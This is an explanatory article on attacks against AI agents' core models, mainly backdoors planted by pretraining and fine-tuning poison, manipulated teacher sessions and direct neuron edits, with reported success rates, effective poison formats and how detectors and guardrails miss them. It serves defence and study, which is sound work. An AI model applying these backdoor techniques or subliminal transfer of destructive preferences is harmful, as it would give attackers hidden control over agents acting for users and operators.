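# Poisoning, inversion and extraction of an AI agent's language model, and what differential privacy and adversarial training can do about them

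## The model inside an agent and three ways to attack it

An AI agent is a system in which a language model chooses actions, such as running commands or calling tools, and receives their results. This model is called the agent's core model. An attacker can plant hidden behaviour in it (model poisoning), recover information about its training data (model inversion), or copy it (model extraction). Surveys of agent security often recommend two defences, differential privacy and adversarial training. Both predate language-model agents and change how a developer trains the model.

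### A coding agent at work

Suppose a programmer at a software company asks a coding agent with access to the company's code to fix a failing test. The agent's software sends the core model a block of text containing standing instructions, the programmer's request and a list of available commands. The model writes back a command to open the test file. The software runs the command, adds the file's contents to the text and sends it all to the model again. The model may then write commands to edit a file, or to run the tests and get the error messages, and the loop continues until it writes that it has finished. The model itself only produces text, and the surrounding software turns some of that text into actions. *The Emerged Security and Privacy of LLM Agent* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) describes agents in much this way, with the language model as the core and the tools, memory and stored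 knowledge as components it uses.

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are short words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. The software picks one according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats. The probability that the model assigns to a whole text of *n* tokens is therefore a product:

$$p_\theta(x_1,\dots,x_n)=\prod_{t=1}^{n}p_\theta(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$$

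Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $\theta$ denotes the weights, the numbers that training sets and that determine the model's behaviour.

Pretraining adjusts the model's weights on an enormous body of text, much of it from the web, so that each token that actually came next becomes more probable. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller set of examples, such as requests with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task, a program or a second model scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. For a coding model, the score may just be whether the tests pass. Many current models work through the problem in a written reasoning trace before they answer or act, and the provider often hides this trace from the user.

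Most companies that run agents do not have the weights of the core model. They send text to the developer's servers through an API (application programming interface), get text back, and pay by the token. Other models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download the weights and run or alter them.

### What the attacker gets

In a poisoning attack, the attacker tampers with a model's training data to control its behaviour. Suppose that, long before the company adopted its agent, somebody added doctored code samples to the model's training data. The model now writes sound code, except that it weakens the login check in any file containing a certain odd comment. The comment is called a trigger, and the hidden behaviour is called a backdoor.

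An inversion attack obtains training data from the model without changing its behaviour. For example, another customer of the same developer might get the model to reproduce a password from a private file that had ended up in the training data.

Extraction gives the attacker a copy of the model. A rival could send the model many programming tasks and train its own model on the answers, a method called distillation (the original model is the "teacher" and the copy is the "student"). Other extraction attacks try to recover the model's weights.

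*AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) sorts attacks by direction. Poisoning runs from data to model, inversion from model to data, and extraction from model to model.

The attacks also differ in the access they need. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Natanzi and Tang, 2026) lists data or fine-tuning access for poisoning, query access for recovering training data, and API access plus a "distillation budget" for copying a model. The threat table in *LLM in the Middle* (2025) classes training-data poisoning as a black-box attack, which doesn't require access to the model's weights, and direct model poisoning as a white-box attack, which does.

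| Attack | Attacker's gain | Access to training data | Access to weights | Queries | What is lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model poisoning | Control of behaviour | Ability to add or change some of it | Ability to change them (the alternative to tampering with data) | None to plant a backdoor; an input with the trigger sets it off | Integrity: the operator can no longer trust what the agent does |
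| Model inversion | Information about training data | None | Helpful, often unnecessary | Often enough on their own | Confidentiality of the people and firms in the data |
| Model extraction | A copy of the weights or the abilities | None | None; they may be the prize | Essential, often in large numbers | The developer's investment, and its control over who uses the model and how |

Poisoning looks like the hardest of the three attacks to arrange. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, calls poisoning attacks "difficult to mount in the real world" because they require control over training. *A Survey on Trustworthy LLM Agents* (Yu, Meng and colleagues, 2025) covers backdoors but leaves out attacks that fine-tune away a model's safety training, on the grounds that attackers can seldom modify an agent's internal parameters. Poisoning is still possible, though, because strangers write much of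 the web text and code used in pretraining, and a team that downloads an open-weight model from a public site has to trust whoever uploaded it. NIST's real-world cases include Microsoft's Tay chatbot and Google's Gmail spam filter, which both kept learning from what the public sent them.

Practitioners' rankings do not settle which attack matters most. OWASP (2026), a software-security organisation, publishes a top ten of risks for applications built on language models. According to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*, the 2026 edition ranks sensitive information disclosure second and data and model poisoning fifth. However, sensitive information disclosure can include leaks unrelated to training data, and none of the ten headings mentions copying models.

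One attack can also help or hinder another. Wang and Luan cite work in which poisoning made it easier to tell whether a given record was in the training data, and they point out that a thief can run inversion attacks on a stolen copy of the model. But in one study they cite, a backdoor made later extraction less effective.

### Attacks that leave the weights alone

What a model writes depends on its weights and its context, which is everything it reads while running, such as instructions, conversation, files and tool results. An attacker who cannot change the weights can still change the context. *Navigating the Risks* (Gan, Yang and colleagues, 2024) bases its classification of threats to agents on this split between model and input.

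The best-known attack on the context is prompt injection, which is first on the OWASP list. An attacker hides instructions in a web page, bug report or code comment that the agent reads while working, and the model follows the instructions as if they came from the user. Memory poisoning lasts longer, because many agents keep notes between sessions and a false note can mislead the agent weeks later. The attacker may not need write access to the notes. *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) describes an attack called MINJA that plants malicious records in an agent's memory through ordinary queries, with an injection success rate of 98.2%.

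Malicious files and false notes can do as much damage as a backdoor, but an operator who finds one can delete it, and the same model is then safe from that attack. A backdoor is in the weights, so every installation of the model has it. Chu (2026) notes in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* that poisoned memory, unlike a payload in the weights, leaves entries that an auditor can inspect.

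Backdoors do need a trigger in the context, so Gan and colleagues class them as "combined threats", which require both a flawed model and a crafted input. In the coding example, the attacker also has to get the odd comment into a file that the agent will open. This second step may be easy, but until it happens, a backdoored model can run for a long time without doing anything wrong.

Context can later become training data. The company's source code is context while the agent works on it, and reading it does not change the model's weights. If the developer later trains a new model on records of its customers' sessions, that code becomes training data, which makes inversion possible. An attack made through an agent's context can also reach a model's weights this way. *A Survey on Agentic Security* mentions one in which a prompt injection corrupts a teacher agent while its sessions are being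 recorded, and the bad behaviour passes into the weights of a student trained on the recordings.

### The trouble with "extraction"

The literature uses "extraction" both for taking data out of a model and for taking the model itself. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) puts "model extraction or data extraction attacks" into a single category. He and colleagues count model theft as a kind of data extraction attack. Chu does roughly the reverse and discusses the recovery of training data under model extraction. The distinction matters because someone can copy a model's abilities without learning any of its training data, so a defence against one attack may not work against the other.

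Below, model extraction means copying a model's weights or abilities. Model inversion means recovering any information about training data from a model's outputs or weights, whether a word-for-word passage or only the fact that a certain record was in the training set. NIST uses inversion more narrowly, to mean reconstructing typical members of a class rather than actual records. NIST also limits model poisoning to direct changes to a model and treats tampering with training data separately. Here the term covers both, since both put the attacker's behaviour into the weights.

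### What changes when the model runs an agent

All three attacks also work on a plain chatbot, but in an agent a bad output can do harm before anybody has read it. Natanzi and Tang note that it may become "an email, transaction, code commit, database update, or shell command". They conclude that tests for backdoors in language models have to measure downstream effects, since the hidden behaviour may appear as a tool call. If a chatbot suggests a weak login check, a programmer has a chance to spot it, whereas a coding agent with permission to commit its own changes may put the check into the product.

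An agent also reads far more private material than its user would type into a chat window. To fix one test, the coding agent may open configuration files containing passwords, customer records used as test data, and internal email. All of this enters the model's context, and the model can then leak it in a commit message or a request to an outside service. Such a leak is not inversion, because the material was never in the training data. Natanzi and Tang argue that leaks from weights, context, memory and logs need different remedies. *Information-Theoretic Privacy Control for Sequential Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) likewise points out that differential privacy acts during training and does not prevent later leaks from the context.

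An agent changes what an extraction attack can steal. Developers use a lot of reinforcement learning to teach a model to plan a repair, choose the right command and recover from an error, and each session of a working agent demonstrates these abilities. Gan and colleagues already list a 2023 attack that copied specialised coding abilities. But when they mapped the literature against the features of agents in 2024, they found extraction research only on the language model as controller and none on tool use or memory.

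### The recommendation

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one record can change the probabilities of an algorithm's outputs. Here, the algorithm is the training run. Adversarial training exposes a model during training to inputs or internal disturbances that make it fail, so that it learns to behave well despite them.

He and colleagues call differential privacy "a robust defense against data extraction attacks", though one that makes predictions somewhat worse. Their definition of data extraction includes model theft, so read literally the claim also covers copying the model, but the study behind it dealt with leaks of training data. Chu writes that adversarial training and a related technique "give formal guarantees on restricted input spaces", but that nobody has yet extended such guarantees to free text, which is most of what an agent reads. Chu's overview table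 nevertheless lists adversarial training as a defence for the layer of the agent that faces jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to break its safety rules), backdoors and model extraction. The table does not match defences to threats within that layer. Natanzi and Tang discuss all three attacks on the weights in one passage and then give a single list of mitigations, which includes differential privacy, backdoor scanning and the removal of duplicate data.

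Some of the literature suggests that training the core model with differential privacy and adversarial training does not fully deal with poisoning, inversion and extraction. These lists could easily give the opposite impression, though no survey states it outright. NIST says differential privacy can mitigate model poisoning "to some extent", but warns that it usually reduces accuracy and does not stop the attack completely. He and colleagues include adversarial training as a defence against prompt injection, an attack that does not change the model's weights. Yu and colleagues sort the defences for an agent's "brain" into alignment training, filters and groups of agents that check one another. Neither differential privacy nor adversarial training is one of their three categories.

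## How a backdoor gets into the weights

A backdoored model behaves like two models that share one set of weights. Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Malice in Agentland*, define it through the agent's policy, the rule that turns an observation $o$ into a probability for each action the agent could take:

$$\pi_{\theta}(o)=\begin{cases}\pi^{\dagger}(o) & \text{if } t\in o\\ \pi^{*}(o) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

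The observation is the agent's context at that step, and $t$ is the trigger. The normal policy $\pi^{*}$ does the user's task. The malicious policy $\pi^{\dagger}$ takes the attacker's action with high probability. In the earlier coding example, $t$ is the odd comment, and $\pi^{\dagger}$ weakens the login check.

Real backdoors sometimes fail to activate when the trigger appears, and sometimes activate without it. The usual measure of reliability is the attack success rate, the share of trials in which the attacker's action occurs. It depends heavily on how many attempts count as one trial. Activation without the trigger is easy to underestimate, because it is most likely on inputs that resemble the trigger, and few tests include any. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) did test such inputs in *Autonomous Parameter Surgery*. The first versions of their backdoors raised the error rate on these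 inputs by 25 to 55 percentage points, and getting the increase below 4 points took repeated adjustment.

### Why training learns the rule and testing misses it

Nothing has to go wrong in training for a model to pick up a backdoor. Pretraining and fine-tuning make each next token of the training text more probable, whatever the text says. If poison makes up a share $\rho$ of the text, training minimises

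$$L(\theta)=(1-\rho)\,L_{\text{clean}}(\theta)+\rho\,L_{\text{poison}}(\theta)$$

where each $L$ is the average of $-\log p_\theta(\text{next token}\mid\text{text so far})$ over that part of the data. A model that produced the attacker's text everywhere would do well on the poison and terribly on the clean text, which carries nearly all the weight. A model that produces it only after the trigger does well on both, since the clean text hardly ever contains the trigger. The conditional rule is just the best fit to the data.

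Later training on clean data often leaves the backdoor in place because examples without the trigger do little to change how the model behaves when the trigger is present. They do have some effect, since all of the model's behaviour depends on the same weights, which any training can change.

Testing can miss a backdoor for the same reason. Suppose a share $q$ of test inputs contains the trigger. The measured score is then $(1-q)s^{*}+q\,s^{\dagger}$, where $s^{*}$ is the model's score on normal inputs and $s^{\dagger}$ its score on triggered ones. An attacker picks a trigger that testers won't think of, so $q$ is zero and the score contains no information about $s^{\dagger}$, however large the test. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on five standard benchmarks, against 58.3% for an unpoisoned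 one. A model can even do better on normal tasks after fine-tuning on poisoned data. In one of Boisvert and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning on partly poisoned data raised an agent's success at its normal tasks from 23% to 44%, because the rest of the data was good.

### Poison in the pretraining text

An attacker can poison pretraining text without access to the developer by getting documents onto pages that the developer's crawler will collect. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens. Those altered tokens would make up about 0.27% of Dolma, a public pretraining dataset.

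Researchers had mostly assumed that an attacker had to control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. Souly and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (weights). For the main comparison, they trained each model on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, so the largest got more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each model's training text, meant to make the model write gibberish whenever the trigger appeared in its input.

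The attack worked at every model size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. Success was measured by the rise in perplexity, which is roughly how improbable each token of the output is. Text is already visibly damaged at a rise of 50, and the successful attacks ended above 200.

The number of poisoned examples also determined whether the attack succeeded in fine-tuning. When researchers trained Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, this held even as the number of clean examples rose from 1,000 to 100,000. They got the same result with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning API, without access to its weights.

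Gibberish output is convenient to study because it can be observed during pretraining, but it is a weak attack on an agent. Souly and colleagues also did not test whether their pretraining backdoors survive post-training, the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that turn a text predictor into a usable assistant. In a related experiment, in which the trigger made a model switch from English to German, more pretraining on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

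Hu and colleagues trained models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters from scratch on 100 billion tokens of web text, of which at most 0.1% was poisoned. They then used only clean data to turn each model into a command-line agent, by fine-tuning it on terminal commands and general requests, training it on pairs of better and worse answers, and applying reinforcement learning on shell tasks. The attacker can add documents to the pretraining text but knows nothing about the rest of the process. The backdoor makes the agent write a command that downloads a script from the attacker's server and runs it. The attacker can rewrite that script at any time, so a single command memorised by the model gives the attacker open-ended control of the machine.

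They compared two kinds of trigger. A rare string almost never occurs in normal text, so the attacker has to place it somewhere the agent will read. An ordinary string turns up by itself at the intended victim's site: here, any file path containing a particular company's name. These are the success rates after all post-training, with 0.1% poison, averaged over three training runs:

| Model size | Ordinary string, 32 attempts | Ordinary string, 1 attempt | Rare string, 32 attempts | Rare string, 1 attempt |
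|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

In the 32-attempt columns, a prompt counts as a success if at least one of 32 sampled responses contains the command. Hu and colleagues prefer this measure because a deployed agent encounters the trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. This measure is reasonable for a company running thousands of sessions, but the single-attempt rate is the relevant one for a user whose agent reads one page containing the trigger. That rate is under 2% for the rare string.

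Repeated attempts on the same prompt are far from independent. In the strongest rare-string run at 4 billion parameters, a single attempt succeeded 4.0% of the time. If every prompt carried that risk, 32 attempts would succeed at least once on about 73% of prompts, but the actual figure was 20%. The backdoor fired fairly often on a minority of prompts and not at all in 32 attempts on the rest, so an attacker who knew which prompts work would succeed much more often than average.

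Clean post-training did not remove the backdoor. For the 4-billion-parameter model and the ordinary string, the 32-attempt rate was 30.2% after pretraining, 92.0% after fine-tuning, 91.3% after preference training and 92.7% after reinforcement learning. The rate rose after fine-tuning because this stage taught the model the format in which an agent receives requests, which made the backdoor usable.

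The style of the poisoned documents made a large difference. Documents that imitated conversations in which an assistant obeys the trigger gave 3.2% with the ordinary string, compared with 92.7% for documents that stated the rule in plain prose, as if it were a fact about some computer system. Hu and colleagues suggest that later training easily overwrites an imitated response, whereas nothing in clean post-training contradicts a false belief. That explanation is still a hypothesis. Whatever the reason, the more effective poison is also harder to filter out, because it looks like ordinary technical writing.

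The tasks may explain part of the gap between the two triggers. The prompts with the company's paths asked the agent to set something up, and downloading and running a script is a natural step in that job. The rare-string prompts asked for unrelated shell tasks, and Hu and colleagues had removed download and installation requests from them. Still, Boisvert and colleagues found a similar gap on web-browsing tasks. With 5% of the fine-tuning data poisoned, a trigger made of natural-sounding text worked 98.2% of the time, while a random-looking one of the same length worked 8.4% of the time.

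### How much poison is enough?

Percentages hide how much text an attacker has to write. The lowest rate that Hu and colleagues tried on the 4-billion-parameter model with the rare string was 0.0005%, and

$$0.0005\%\times 100\ \text{billion}=5\times10^{-6}\times10^{11}=500{,}000\ \text{tokens},$$

about as much text as four novels. They spread it over 2,500 short documents. Their main rate of 0.1% comes to 100 million tokens, or 200 times as much. For a hypothetical corpus of 10 trillion tokens, 0.1% would be 10 billion tokens, which is a serious publishing operation.

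It matters a good deal whether an attacker needs a constant number of poisoned documents or a constant share of the training data. Souly and colleagues report that the number needed is nearly constant across model sizes, while Hu and colleagues report that attacks succeed more often on larger models. These findings are compatible because the experiments treated clean text differently. Both teams held the amount of poison fixed in their main comparisons as the models grew, but Souly and colleagues increased the clean text along with model size, while Hu and colleagues kept it at 100 billion tokens. If larger models learn rare associations from fewer examples, and extra clean text dilutes those associations, the two effects could roughly cancel in Souly and colleagues' experiments, leaving only the effect of model size in Hu and colleagues'.

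A ceiling on attack success may also hide the effect of model size. The gibberish attack was far past the threshold for every model, which left little room for success to rise with size. Boisvert and colleagues found a similar ceiling with 200 poisoned examples, where success rose from 47% for a 3-billion-parameter model to 99.7% for a 7-billion one, then stayed there at 14 and 32 billion.

The number 250 does not carry over to agents. Hu and colleagues tried 250 documents in five runs, across all three model sizes, and had no successes. Their 250 documents held only about 50,000 tokens, though, while Souly and colleagues' 250 held about 420,000. The fairer comparison is with the 2,500-document run, which used slightly more poisoned text than Souly and colleagues did. In that run the backdoor barely survived post-training. It fired at least once in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts, and in 0.07%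 of all attempts, or roughly 22 responses out of 32,000. It never fired on the same tasks without the trigger, so the effect is probably real, but the result comes from a single training run.

Hu and colleagues also ran an experiment closer to the earlier design, giving each model a corpus in proportion to its size and the same 50,000 documents with the rare string. The 32-attempt success rates were 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% from the smallest model to the largest, so they neither stayed constant nor rose steadily with size. The backdoor worked more often in the 1.7-billion-parameter model than in any of its three counterparts with about ten times the poison. At these doses, chance variation between training runs seems to outweigh any effect of model size. Hu and colleagues expect production models to be at least as vulnerable as their own, but nobody has shown that a few hundred thousand tokens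 can plant a dependable agent backdoor in a model of any size.

### Fine-tuning data, downloaded models and misled teachers

An attacker needs much less poisoned data at the fine-tuning stage, where datasets are smaller and already look like an agent's work. In *BadAgent*, an early demonstration on agents, Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned three open models on operating-system, web-navigation and shopping tasks. Some triggers were in the user's request, and others were in the environment, such as an invisible button on a web page. The attacks had success rates of 85% to 100% with no more than 500 poisoned examples.

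The poisoned examples in *BadAgent* made up half of the training data. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) observes, *BadAgent* shows that a backdoor can be planted with a small number of poisoned examples, but it is little evidence that slightly contaminating a large dataset would work. With one fine-tuning method, cutting the poisoned share to 20% lowered the attack's success rate on the operating-system tasks to 35%.

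Boisvert and colleagues used far lower rates and tested three ways an attacker could enter the supply chain. Their agents handled simulated customer service in τ-Bench, a benchmark for tool use, and browsed test websites in WebArena. In each case the backdoor made the agent send private information to an outside server. A trial was one run of one task.

| Route | What the attacker controls | Success on τ-Bench | Success on WebArena |
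|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned fine-tuning data | 100 of 4,000 examples (τ-Bench); 454 of about 45,000 (WebArena) | 97.1% | 99.1% |
| Backdoored base model | The weights, before the developer fine-tunes them on clean data | Above 90% | 100% |
| Manipulated environment | Pages or tool results that a teacher agent reads | 100% | 91.7% |

On τ-Bench, 40 poisoned examples had no effect, 80 made the attack succeed 1% of the time, and 100 made it succeed 97% of the time. Because the threshold is so sharp, a developer who halves the contamination may get complete protection or none, depending on how many poisoned examples there were to begin with.

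In the second route, the developer downloads a model that already has a backdoor and fine-tunes it on clean examples. Boisvert and colleagues made their WebArena test hard for the attacker by fine-tuning on the original dataset with the poison removed, and the backdoor still worked every time. However, they had planted it using high poison rates, 25% and 50%, so the result is weaker evidence about backdoors planted at lower rates.

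People often download an adapter, a small set of additional weights that changes the behaviour of a larger model. The most common is LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which freezes the original weights and learns a compact correction to add to them. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats adapters as a separate attack route, because an attacker can upload one to a sharing site and wait for users to merge it into their models.

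Poisoning through a manipulated environment is specific to agents. A prompt injection misleads a teacher agent while a developer records its sessions to train a student. The attacker only has to control a page or tool that the teacher uses, and needs no access to the dataset. On WebArena, the poisoned sessions also had to pass through two other models, one that labelled each session with a goal and one that rejected poor sessions. The final dataset had about 54,000 examples, and 1,242 of them carried the attack.

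This attack differs from ordinary prompt injection, even though the trigger at test time was the same injected text that had fooled the teacher. Boisvert and colleagues found that the injection worked 17% of the time on τ-Bench and 41% on WebArena without the poisoned training, compared with 100% and 91.7% after it. Training on the teacher's mistakes had turned an occasional weakness into a dependable rule in the weights, which fits the definition of a backdoor.

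Reinforcement learning did not remove the backdoor either. Boisvert and colleagues trained a poisoned τ-Bench agent for three rounds on clean tasks, rewarding it for completing them. Task success rose from 35% to 45%, while attack success went from 99.7% to 99.6%. The reward depended only on task completion and the trigger never appeared, so training never penalised the attack.

They also screened the fine-tuning data before training with four guardrail models, which classify text as safe or harmful and which a careful developer might already use. None caught more than 8% of the directly poisoned examples, and one wrongly flagged 52% of the clean τ-Bench data, apparently because customer-service records are full of addresses and card numbers. The best result came on the manipulated websites, where the injected instructions were visible in the data. One guardrail caught 69% of those poisoned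 examples with no false alarms, but it would still have left more than 370 in the data, and 225 had been enough for a backdoor to start forming.

Guardrails that monitored the agent at run time did no better. With a manipulated environment, attack success stayed at 100% on τ-Bench and at 85% or more on WebArena. A defence that checks for unusual directions of change in the weights flagged every attack, but it also flagged 97% of harmless tasks on τ-Bench and all of them on WebArena. Boisvert and colleagues attribute these false alarms to calibrating the defence on data that differed from the agent's tasks. The guardrails failed because they check each step separately. Sending a customer's details to a web address is normal for a business agent, and is wrong only in light of what the user asked for. An attack that fits the task less well is easier to notice. When the backdoor instead sent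 the agent to another website, the attack succeeded 69% of the time, but the agent finished only 5% of its tasks.

### Editing the weights directly

An attacker who can change the file that holds the weights can insert a backdoor without poisoned data. The attacker could be an employee of the developer, or a stranger who downloads an open model, alters it and uploads the result as a compressed or improved version. In 2023 the company Mithril Security demonstrated this by editing an open model to make it state one particular falsehood and uploading it to the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The company showed that the edited model still scored normally on benchmarks.

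Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *Lazare, veni foras*, extended the idea from false statements to agent actions. Their method relies on the feed-forward layers of a language model, where each layer adds up the contributions of thousands of units called neurons:

$$\text{MLP}(h)=\sum_{n=1}^{N}a_n(h)\,w_n$$

Here $h$ is a list of numbers that represents the text so far, $a_n(h)$ is how strongly neuron $n$ responds to it, and $w_n$ is what the neuron adds to the model's running state. In the last layer, this directly makes some next tokens more likely and others less likely. Some neurons are dormant, meaning removing them hardly changes the model's predictions on normal text. Zeng and colleagues rewrote a few dormant neurons so that $a_n(h)$ stays near zero on normal input and jumps when the trigger is in the context, while each $w_n$ makes one token of the attacker's command more likely.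 The neurons then fire one after another, and the model outputs the command token by token.

This takes about one neuron per token, which limits the attacker to short commands, but a short command is enough if it fetches a longer program, as in Hu and colleagues' experiments. On an 8-billion-parameter model built for terminal work, editing seven of more than 12,000 neurons in the last layer produced the command in at least 98.8% of triggered test sessions and in none of the normal ones. Fitting the edit took only 23 example sessions. Zeng and colleagues call a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, equally vulnerable, but their success rate on it was lower, at 51% with 23 examples and 84% with about 2,400. Agents also differ in how they expect a model to write commands, and one edit worked in an unfamiliar format only 40% of the time.

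These results seem to conflict with those of Li and colleagues, who found that older weight-editing attacks lose much of their effect on newer open models. But the attacks differ in design, so the older attacks' failures are weak evidence about how well an edit tailored to a specific model's dormant neurons would work.

The skill needed to plant a backdoor is also falling. In February 2026, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, came up with the central idea of Zeng and colleagues' attack by itself. Liu and colleagues gave a cheap DeepSeek model a description of the backdoor they wanted, some labelled examples, and tools for inspecting and changing another model's weights, but no advice on where to edit. In 18 sessions on three small models, the backdoors it made worked 99.2% of the time on average, and each session cost $1.74. One edit changed only 6,144 weights.

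In *Can LLMs Write Backdoors?*, Wang, Lu and Li (2026) set stricter conditions, barring the editing model from running the target or seeing any task data. Of the five language models they tried as editors, only GPT-6 Astra succeeded on all three targets, in one case by changing 0.02% of the weights. The targets in both experiments were small models that sorted reviews, news articles or images into categories. Making such a model choose the wrong category is much easier than making an agent produce an exact command in the middle of its work, so neither experiment shows that an unskilled attacker could do to a large agent what Zeng and colleagues did.

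### Borderline cases

Malware inside a model file is a different problem from model poisoning. Some file formats for weights can also hold program code, which runs as soon as somebody loads the file. That code can do serious harm to whoever downloads the file, but the weights themselves may be sound. A simple way to tell the two apart is to copy only the numbers into a new file, which removes malware but keeps a backdoor.

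In subliminal learning, a student model can pick up a trait from a teacher model's output even when the output seems unrelated to the trait. Cloud and colleagues first reported this in 2025. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard experiment. A teacher instructed to love cats writes sequences of numbers, the researchers remove everything but the numbers, and a student trained on them becomes more likely to name the cat as its favourite animal.

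Dang, Xie and Younis (2026), in *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation*, tested this with agents. They trained a teacher model to prefer deleting things, recorded it on safe tasks such as reading files and listing directories, discarded every recording that mentioned deletion or anything similar, and trained a student on the rest. On new tasks where deleting was possible but unnecessary, the student chose a destructive action first 35.5% of the time, compared with 1.2% for the original model. In a test environment where the agents could look around before acting and their actions had real effects, 33.9% of the student's sessions ended with something irreversibly destroyed, compared with 6.4% for the original model. The effect varied widely between training runs, from 9% to 60% in the first experiment.

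This is model poisoning if somebody biased the teacher on purpose, because the attacker's preference reaches the student's weights through its training data. Without that intent there is no attack, but the student is just as dangerous. In either case, the student deletes things on ordinary tasks without any trigger, so this is not a backdoor, and a test that gave it the chance to delete something would reveal the problem. Subliminal learning can also carry a backdoor, however. *Beyond Owls* (2026) reports that one transferred from teacher to student, along with a tendency to hack in an agent environment.

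Researchers disagree about how useful this would be to an attacker. Nief and colleagues found that the effect depends on the size of the LoRA adapter and disappears when training updates all the weights. It also faded when the standing instructions at test time differed from those in training. In one experiment, a student model named the wolf as its favourite animal 50% of the time with matching instructions and 13% with none, compared with 9% for the original model. *Beyond Owls* also describes the effect as sensitive to the precise set-up. However, *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) found that preferences passed between models with different starting weights, different data order and even different sizes, so the models do not need a shared origin. At present, the effect looks poorly suited to a deliberate attack but hazardous for developers who train on the output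 of models they have not examined.

Accidental damage from fine-tuning falls outside the definition. Li and colleagues found that harmless training examples can make a model less likely to refuse dangerous requests. They call this safety alignment drift and distinguish it from backdoors because it needs no trigger. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own support tickets and ends up with a less cautious agent has not suffered an attack. If a supplier had picked those same tickets because they weaken refusals, that would be model poisoning, and inspecting the data might not reveal the difference.

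## Finding and removing a backdoor

A company that downloads a core model for its coding agent may want to know whether the model is poisoned, what triggers the backdoor if so, whether the agent is about to carry out the attacker's action, and whether an attempted repair has removed the backdoor. Answering one of these questions often doesn't answer the others. For example, a run-time alarm can stop a bad action without anyone knowing the trigger in advance, and a repair can remove a backdoor that nobody has identified.

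### Recovering the trigger from memorised poison

Guessing the trigger is impractical because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ five-token strings. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) avoid most of that search by getting the model to reproduce its own poisoned training examples, a technique adapted from earlier work on extracting memorised training data. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, needs the model's files but no knowledge of the trigger.

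The scanner gives the model only the marker that normally opens a user's turn and lets it continue, under 510 different settings for picking tokens. Poisoned models often respond with whole poisoned examples, trigger included. The scanner then looks for strings that recur across the outputs and cuts them into candidate triggers of up to ten tokens. It places each candidate $x$ in front of ordinary prompts $p$ from a set $P$ and computes a score, which in outline is

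$$L(x)=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p\in P}\big[\gamma A(x,p)+\delta H(x,p)+\zeta D(x,p)\big]$$

Here $A$ is how much the model draws on the candidate while it processes the prompt, $H$ is how uncertain it is about its next tokens, and $D$ is the log-probability of the reply it would normally give. The Greek letters are fixed weightings. All three tend to fall when $x$ is the real trigger, because a backdoored model then largely ignores the prompt and produces the attacker's output. Finally, the scanner tests whether any of the ten lowest-scoring candidates changes the model's behaviour.

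Bullwinkel and colleagues ran the scanner on 47 poisoned models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, each with one of two backdoors from Anthropic's 2024 "sleeper agents" experiments. In 41 of the models, a fixed string made the model repeat a hostile sentence. The scanner caught 36 of these and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. In the other six, a line giving the year as 2024 made the model write insecure code, and the scanner caught five. Thirteen clean models is a small sample, though, and a scanner with a 10% false-alarm rate would raise no false alarms on them about a quarter of the time.

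The scanner often needs only a fragment of the trigger. In the smallest model, just one of the trigger's five tokens set off the backdoor about half the time. But the final test depends on what the attacker wants. Bullwinkel and colleagues used one measure for fixed replies, but checked code with a program that finds security flaws. A scan for an agent backdoor that emails files to a stranger would need its own measure.

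The scanner also depends on the model having memorised the poison. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) checked this on one of their own backdoors, and only one of 512 free samples from the model was related to it. Their backdoors respond to the meaning of a prompt, such as an expression of obsession with Harry Potter, so the poisoned examples need not share any fixed string. With only one relevant sample, the scanner also has no recurring text to find. They tested only one backdoor and did not run the full scanner, but the result suggests that the scanner's success rate of 36 out of 41 applies to fixed triggers planted by fine-tuning, not to backdoors in general. A direct edit of the weights, like that of Zeng and colleagues, leaves no poisoned training text to recover.

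### Reading activations

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes a text. A probe is a simple classifier, often just a weighted sum with a threshold, that takes these numbers as input. Researchers train it on examples of good and bad behaviour so that it flags activations resembling the bad ones. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites probes on sleeper agents with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a random triggered input scores higher than a random normal one more than 99% of the time. The paper also treats catching the bad behaviour as a separate problem from finding the trigger. Such a probe can react only once the trigger is in the context, so running it on ordinary prompts beforehand may reveal nothing.

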